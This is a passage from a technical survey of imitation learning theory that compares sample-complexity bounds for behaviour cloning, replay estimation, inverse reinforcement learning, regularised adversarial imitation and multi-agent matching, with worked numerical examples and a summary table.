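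Swamy and colleagues prove that this slow rate occurs in a problem with two states and two actions. A run starts in state 2 with probability $1/\sqrt{N}$ and otherwise in state 1. From state 1, either action leads to each state with equal probability. From state 2, the expert's action also does this, while the other action, "stay", keeps the agent in state 2. After this first move the state never changes, and each later step in state 1 earns a reward of 1.

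The recordings will rarely split evenly between the states after the first move. Suppose they overstate state 2 by at least one standard deviation, $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, which happens about 16% of the time. Playing "stay" then has two effects on the learner's mismatch, measured as a sum of absolute differences:

- It adds at most $2/\sqrt{N}$ at the first step, because the expert never played "stay".
- It removes $1/\sqrt{N}$ at each of the $H-1$ later steps, because the learner spends more time in state 2.

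With four or more steps the saving is larger, so the learner plays "stay" whenever it starts in state 2. Its gap is $(H-1)/(2\sqrt{N})$, or about 1.6 for a run of 100 steps and 1,000 demonstrations. About 32 of those demonstrations start in state 2, and the expert plays the other action in all of them, while behavioural cloning would need only one to learn that action. In the two-room example, the learner made the same mistake when it played B to match a chance excess of visits to the right room.

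### Replay estimation, step by step

Cloning ignores what the learner knows about the environment, and matching ignores what it knows about the expert's choices. Replay estimation uses both to produce a better estimate of the expert's frequencies, which the learner then matches. In a problem with few states, the method of Swamy and colleagues works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
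2. From the first half, list the states in which the expert's action is known at each step, and train a clone.
3. Run the clone many times in a simulator. Keep each run up to the point where it first reaches a state that is not on the list.
4. From the second half, keep only the parts of each recording that come after such a state.
5. Add the two sets of frequencies together, and find the policy whose frequencies are closest to the total.

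The simulated runs and the recordings cover complementary parts of the expert's behaviour. As long as a run has visited only listed states, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have, so simulation gives the right frequencies. Once a run has visited an unlisted state, its later course depends on an action that the clone would have to guess, so the method uses the recordings for what follows, even if the run returns to a listed state.

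This reduces the sampling error because the recordings now have to cover only a small part of the total. From the calculation for cloning, a run of the expert reaches an unlisted state with probability $m$ of order $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$. An outcome with probability $p_i$ has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{p_i/N}$. Over $|\mathcal{S}|$ outcomes whose probabilities sum to $m$, these errors total at most

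$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,m}{N}}\approx\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{H}}{N}.$$

Multiplying by $H$ steps gives $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N$. Since $m$ cannot exceed 1, the ordinary matching bound also holds, so the gap is at most of the order of the smaller one:

$$\min\left\{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}}{N},\;H\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N}}\right\}.$$

The first expression is smaller once $N$ exceeds $|\mathcal{S}|H$. Swamy and colleagues put the threshold at $\sqrt{H}$ in an appendix, but that does not follow from the two expressions. They also cite a 2021 proof that no method can improve on the $H^{3/2}/N$ rate in the worst case, even with three states.

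The idea of replay estimation came from Rajaraman and colleagues, whose Mimic-MD algorithm obtained the same bound in 2020. Mimic-MD forces the learner to copy every action recorded in the first half of the demonstrations, and matches frequencies only after the learner reaches a state not recorded there. This requires optimising polynomials of degree $H$ in the action probabilities, which is generally hard to do exactly. Replay estimation changes only the target frequencies, so any matching algorithm can use it.

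Known states can't be listed in a continuous space, so Swamy and colleagues train several clones from different starting weights and treat a state as known to the extent that the clones agree there. They tested this on simulated robots in runs of about 1,000 steps, using at most 20 demonstrations and 100 simulated runs of the clone. On one walking task with 12 demonstrations, replay estimation nearly reached the expert's performance, while plain matching made almost no progress.

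That task was nearly deterministic, so random transitions cannot explain much of the improvement. The team suggests that random starting positions created enough variation for the replays to smooth out. After first publishing the results, the team tuned its baseline and fixed bugs in its own method, replay estimation. On the tasks with added noise, these changes raised the baseline's scores and lowered replay estimation's, but replay estimation still did significantly better.

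### Cloning when one rule covers every step

Most practical policies use a single network that applies the same rule at every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning's quadratic growth can disappear for such policies if the learner minimises the usual log loss over a class $\Pi$ of policies that contains the expert's.

A short argument gives the result when no policy in the class randomises. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a run of the expert. The candidate agrees with all $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that survives the data has

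$$p\le\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

A candidate policy and the expert act identically until they first disagree, so the gap in their expected total reward is at most $pR$, where $p$ is the probability that they disagree at some point in an episode and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The older analysis took the expression that bounds $p$ and used it to bound the average error rate per step instead. It then multiplied by $H$, the number of steps, and by $R$, the most reward an error can lose. Each part of that calculation is tight in some problem, but the two worst cases do not occur together.

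Foster and colleagues replace $p$ with the squared Hellinger distance between whole trajectories, so their analysis also covers learners that randomise. Their bound is $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, where $R$ is the maximum total reward. If each step can earn up to 1, $R=H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If the total reward is at most 1, as when a run either succeeds or fails, $H$ does not appear in the bound.

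This does not contradict the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, because the size of the class can depend on the horizon. With 50 states and two actions, there are $2^{50}$ fixed rules but $2^{50H}$ policies that can change at every step. For runs of 100 steps, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the short argument bounds the gap by 3.8 for fixed rules and by 347 for policies that can change. The second bound is useless because no gap can exceed 100. A recording of 100 steps provides up to 100 examples of a fixed rule, but only one example of each step's rule if the rule can change.

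The bound is also not very informative when the class is huge and there is little data. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Hopper with one demonstration, the clone's gap grew much faster than the horizon. The bound in that case is far above the largest possible gap, because a neural network has so many possible settings.

In experiments with more data, Foster and colleagues scaled rewards so that the maximum total did not depend on the horizon. The clone's gap to the expert did not grow with longer runs on a simulated walker, and it shrank slightly on the Atari game BeamRider. Results for language generation were less uniform, but performance was again largely independent of length.

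They also prove a lower bound of order $H/N$ for two states, two actions and two candidate policies. It applies even if the learner knows the transitions, can consult the expert while acting, and can recover from any mistake at a cost of 1. Consulting the expert can still help if the policy changes at every step. In that case DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches, has a bound that replaces $R$ with the cost of making one mistake and then letting the expert take over.

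### Experts that randomise

If the expert randomises, the learner has to estimate probabilities as well as choices. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin to choose between two rooms. The left room gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, and the right room gives none. With 1,000 demonstrations, the recorded share of left turns is typically off by 1.6 percentage points, so the expected reward of a clone that copies this share differs from the expert's by about 1.6.

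The bound of Foster and colleagues for this case is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{N}}+\frac{R\log N\,\log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. It is the sum, over all steps, of the average squared difference between the value of the chosen action and the average value of the expert's actions in that state. In the coin example, $\sigma$ is 50, and $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ is the 1.6 above. In the worst case, $\sigma$ is of order $H$, so the gap is of order $H/\sqrt{N}$. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this order in the worst case.

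If the expert never randomises, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the fast rate returns. The same is true if the expert randomises only between equally good actions. For example, the fast rate holds for a driver who passes an obstacle on either side with equal success, as long as the learner's policy class can represent both choices.

Rajaraman and colleagues appear to prove a stronger result, an average gap of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2\log N/N$ even for experts that randomise. The results differ because this one averages the gap over datasets. In the coin example, the clone gains as often as it loses over many datasets, so its average gap is zero, but the error from a single dataset is still about 1.6.

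### Inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards

The rates so far are bounds on lost reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) instead bound the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the expert's trajectory distribution from the learner's, for entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning with rewards linear in $d$ features. They prove that, with $N$ demonstrations, the learner's divergence exceeds that of the best policy in the class by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

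The demonstrations enter this problem only through the average feature values. An error in those averages, typically of size $1/\sqrt{N}$, tilts the loss function slightly. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, a small tilt moves its lowest point by a distance proportional to the error. The original loss at this new point exceeds its minimum by an amount that grows with the square of that distance, which gives $1/N$. The theorem therefore assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that no two sets of weights produce the same policy. It also needs enough demonstrations to put the learner near the minimum.

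The expert need not be optimal for any reward in the class. If the learner's only feature is the steering angle, the best policy in the class still has a divergence of about 0.41 from the racing driver at the obstacle. A calculation with the same bowl shape shows that learning from $N$ demonstrations adds about $0.75/N$ to this divergence on average. With 1,000 demonstrations it adds less than 0.001, so almost all of the error comes from the class of rewards and more data would hardly help.

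The constant in front of $1/N$ can be much larger than the number of features, $d$. It depends on an effective dimension $d_\star$, which measures the variation in the recorded features relative to the curvature of the loss. If transitions are deterministic and the reward class contains the expert's reward, $d_\star$ is $d$ times the entropy weight. If transitions are random, $d_\star$ can be larger.

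In the two rooms, suppose each step in the right room costs 1, and the expert follows the entropy-regularised optimum, which plays B with probability 0.011. There is only one weight to learn, and the entropy weight is 1, but $d_\star$ is about 92. The learner infers the cost from how often the expert reached the right room, and A's coin flip affects that number far more than the expert's rare use of B. With 100,000 demonstrations, the average excess divergence is about 0.0005. Fitting the same cost by maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions would give about 0.000005.

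The optimal policies in this setting always randomise. For such experts, the general bound of Foster and colleagues turns a divergence of order $1/N$ into a reward gap of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the gap may not shrink as fast as the divergence.

### Penalties on both players

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved a fast rate for adversarial imitation in an environment the learner does not know. The learner has $N$ demonstrations and can run $K$ episodes of its own. A squared penalty with weight $\alpha$ limits the reward, averaged over the visits of both expert and learner. A Kullback-Leibler penalty with weight $\tau$ keeps the policy near a reference. In each episode, the algorithm does three things:

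1. It estimates action values for the current reward from all past transitions, and adds a bonus for state-action pairs that the learner has explored little. The new policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{Q/\tau}$.
2. It runs this policy once.
3. It changes the reward to separate the new run from the demonstrations, with a limit on the size of the change that tightens as data accumulate.

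At the end, the learner picks one of its $K$ policies at random and follows it. For fixed penalty weights, the theorem bounds the regularised saddle-point gap by order $1/K+1/N$, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the horizon and the richness of the function classes.

The squared penalty produces the $1/N$ term by limiting the effect of sampling error. An error of size $e$ can shift the reward player's objective by an amount proportional to $ex$, where $x$ is the change in the reward. The penalty subtracts about $\alpha x^2$. The difference, $ex-\alpha x^2$, is never more than $e^2/(4\alpha)$, and $e^2$ is of order $1/N$. The policy penalty has a similar effect on planning errors. Both effects weaken as the penalties shrink, so the bound grows like $1/\alpha$ and $1/\tau$.

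The quantity in the theorem measures how much either player could still gain in the game with both penalties included, which is different from the imitation gap. When it is zero, the learner has solved that game, but the solution is generally not the expert's policy. In the one-state problem, the expert plays the first action 90% of the time. With both penalty weights set to 1, the two agents' visits weighted equally and a uniform reference, the regularised solution plays it 72% of the time. If that action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, the learner earns 0.18 less per decision than the expert, however large $N$ and $K$ are.

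Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A $1/N$ bound on the plain gap for every expert would contradict the lower bound for experts that randomise. Shrinking the penalties as data accumulate does not avoid this limit. If the loss from the policy penalty is proportional to $\tau$, the total error behaves like $\tau+1/(\tau K)$, which is smallest at $\tau=1/\sqrt{K}$ and is then of order $1/\sqrt{K}$. The fast rate is useful to someone who wants the regularised policy itself, perhaps because they trust the reference policy.

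### The bounds side by side

The table gives how many demonstrations bring each bound down to $\varepsilon$. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors, the number of states and the size of the policy or reward class. A simulator can replace known transitions if it is accurate and the learner can run it often enough.

| Method | Main assumptions | Quantity bounded | Demonstrations | Interaction |
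|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Expert never randomises; its rule may change at every step | Average imitation gap | $H^2/\varepsilon$ | None |
| Matching recorded frequencies | Same as for cloning | Average imitation gap | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Known transitions |
| Replay estimation | Same as for cloning | Imitation gap | Smaller of $H^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ and $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Known transitions |
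| Log-loss cloning | Expert never randomises; one rule for all steps; class contains the expert | Imitation gap | $H/\varepsilon$ | None |
| Log-loss cloning | Expert may randomise; one rule for all steps; class contains the expert | Imitation gap | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | None |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, linear rewards | Fixed entropy weight; no two sets of weights give the same policy | Trajectory divergence, beyond the best in the class | $d_\star/\varepsilon$ | Known transitions |
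| Adversarial imitation with two penalties | Fixed penalty weights; convex reward class | Regularised saddle-point gap | $H/\varepsilon$ | $H^5/\varepsilon$ episodes |

For replay estimation with $H=100$ and $N=1{,}000$, the first expression, $H^{3/2}/N$, is $1{,}000/1{,}000=1$, and the second, $H/\sqrt{N}$, is $100/31.6$, or about 3.2. The smaller is 1, so the bound allows a loss of about 1% of the maximum return. Cloning's bound is $10{,}000/1{,}000=10$ and matching's is 3.2. The simulated runs in replay estimation add an error of about $H$ divided by the square root of the number of runs, so reducing this error to 1 takes about 10,000 runs.

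Leaving out the number of states makes these figures optimistic and can change the ranking. With 50 states, cloning's bound exceeds the maximum loss of 100, so it is useless. The bound for matching is 22. Replay estimation has the same bound, because 1,000 demonstrations are fewer than the 5,000 it needs to improve on matching.

The method in the last row needs few demonstrations but many episodes. At $H=100$, the factor $H^5$ is ten billion. The episode count is an upper bound and real training may need far fewer, so it is not an estimate of how long to train.

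### When other agents can respond

With one agent, a learner that matches the expert's occupancy exactly earns the same as the expert under every reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* studies several agents, each with its own reward. The experts are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could gain by changing its policy alone. The paper measures the learned policies by their Nash gap, the most that any one agent could gain by deviating while the others keep to their learned policies.

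If the experts visit every state, exactly matching their state-action frequencies still recovers the equilibrium, because those frequencies determine every agent's action probabilities in every state. If the experts leave some states unvisited, even a perfect match can leave a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same order as the largest possible return.

Suppose a shop never undercuts its rival because the rival would match the cut at once. Recordings of the two shops contain no price cuts. A learner that replaces the rival can match the recordings exactly and still leave its price unchanged when the other shop cuts. The other shop can then profit from undercutting, which it could not do against the expert. More demonstrations would not help, because the experts never cut their prices. A different regulariser would not help either, because $\psi^*$ depends only on the difference between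 the learner's and experts' occupancies, which is already zero.

Matching only how often the experts visit each state can fail even when they visit every state. The paper's counterexample is a game with three states and two players who share the same rewards. The experts always choose the same action as each other and earn an average of 2/3 per step. A learned pair that always chooses different actions visits each state as often as the experts do but earns −1 per step. Either learned player could do better by switching, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the Nash gap is at least 16.7, out of a maximum of 20.

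Small matching errors are also hard to interpret. Even if the whole game is known, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium from scratch. This holds even for games where two players each act once.

The exception is an equilibrium of dominant strategies, in which each expert's policy is best whatever the others do. A deviating agent cannot do better than its expert's policy, so the learners' mistakes create no new ways to exploit them. For $n$ agents with a cloning error of $\epsilon$ each, the Nash gap is at most $2n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The cloning error is the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities, averaged over the experts' states. With two agents and a discount of 0.9, the bound is $400\epsilon$, which is informative only when the error is below 0.05.

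For other equilibria, the paper adds a term to the bound for how far an agent's best response can move when the other agents' policies change slightly. In some games, an arbitrarily small change moves the best response as far as possible, which makes the bound useless.
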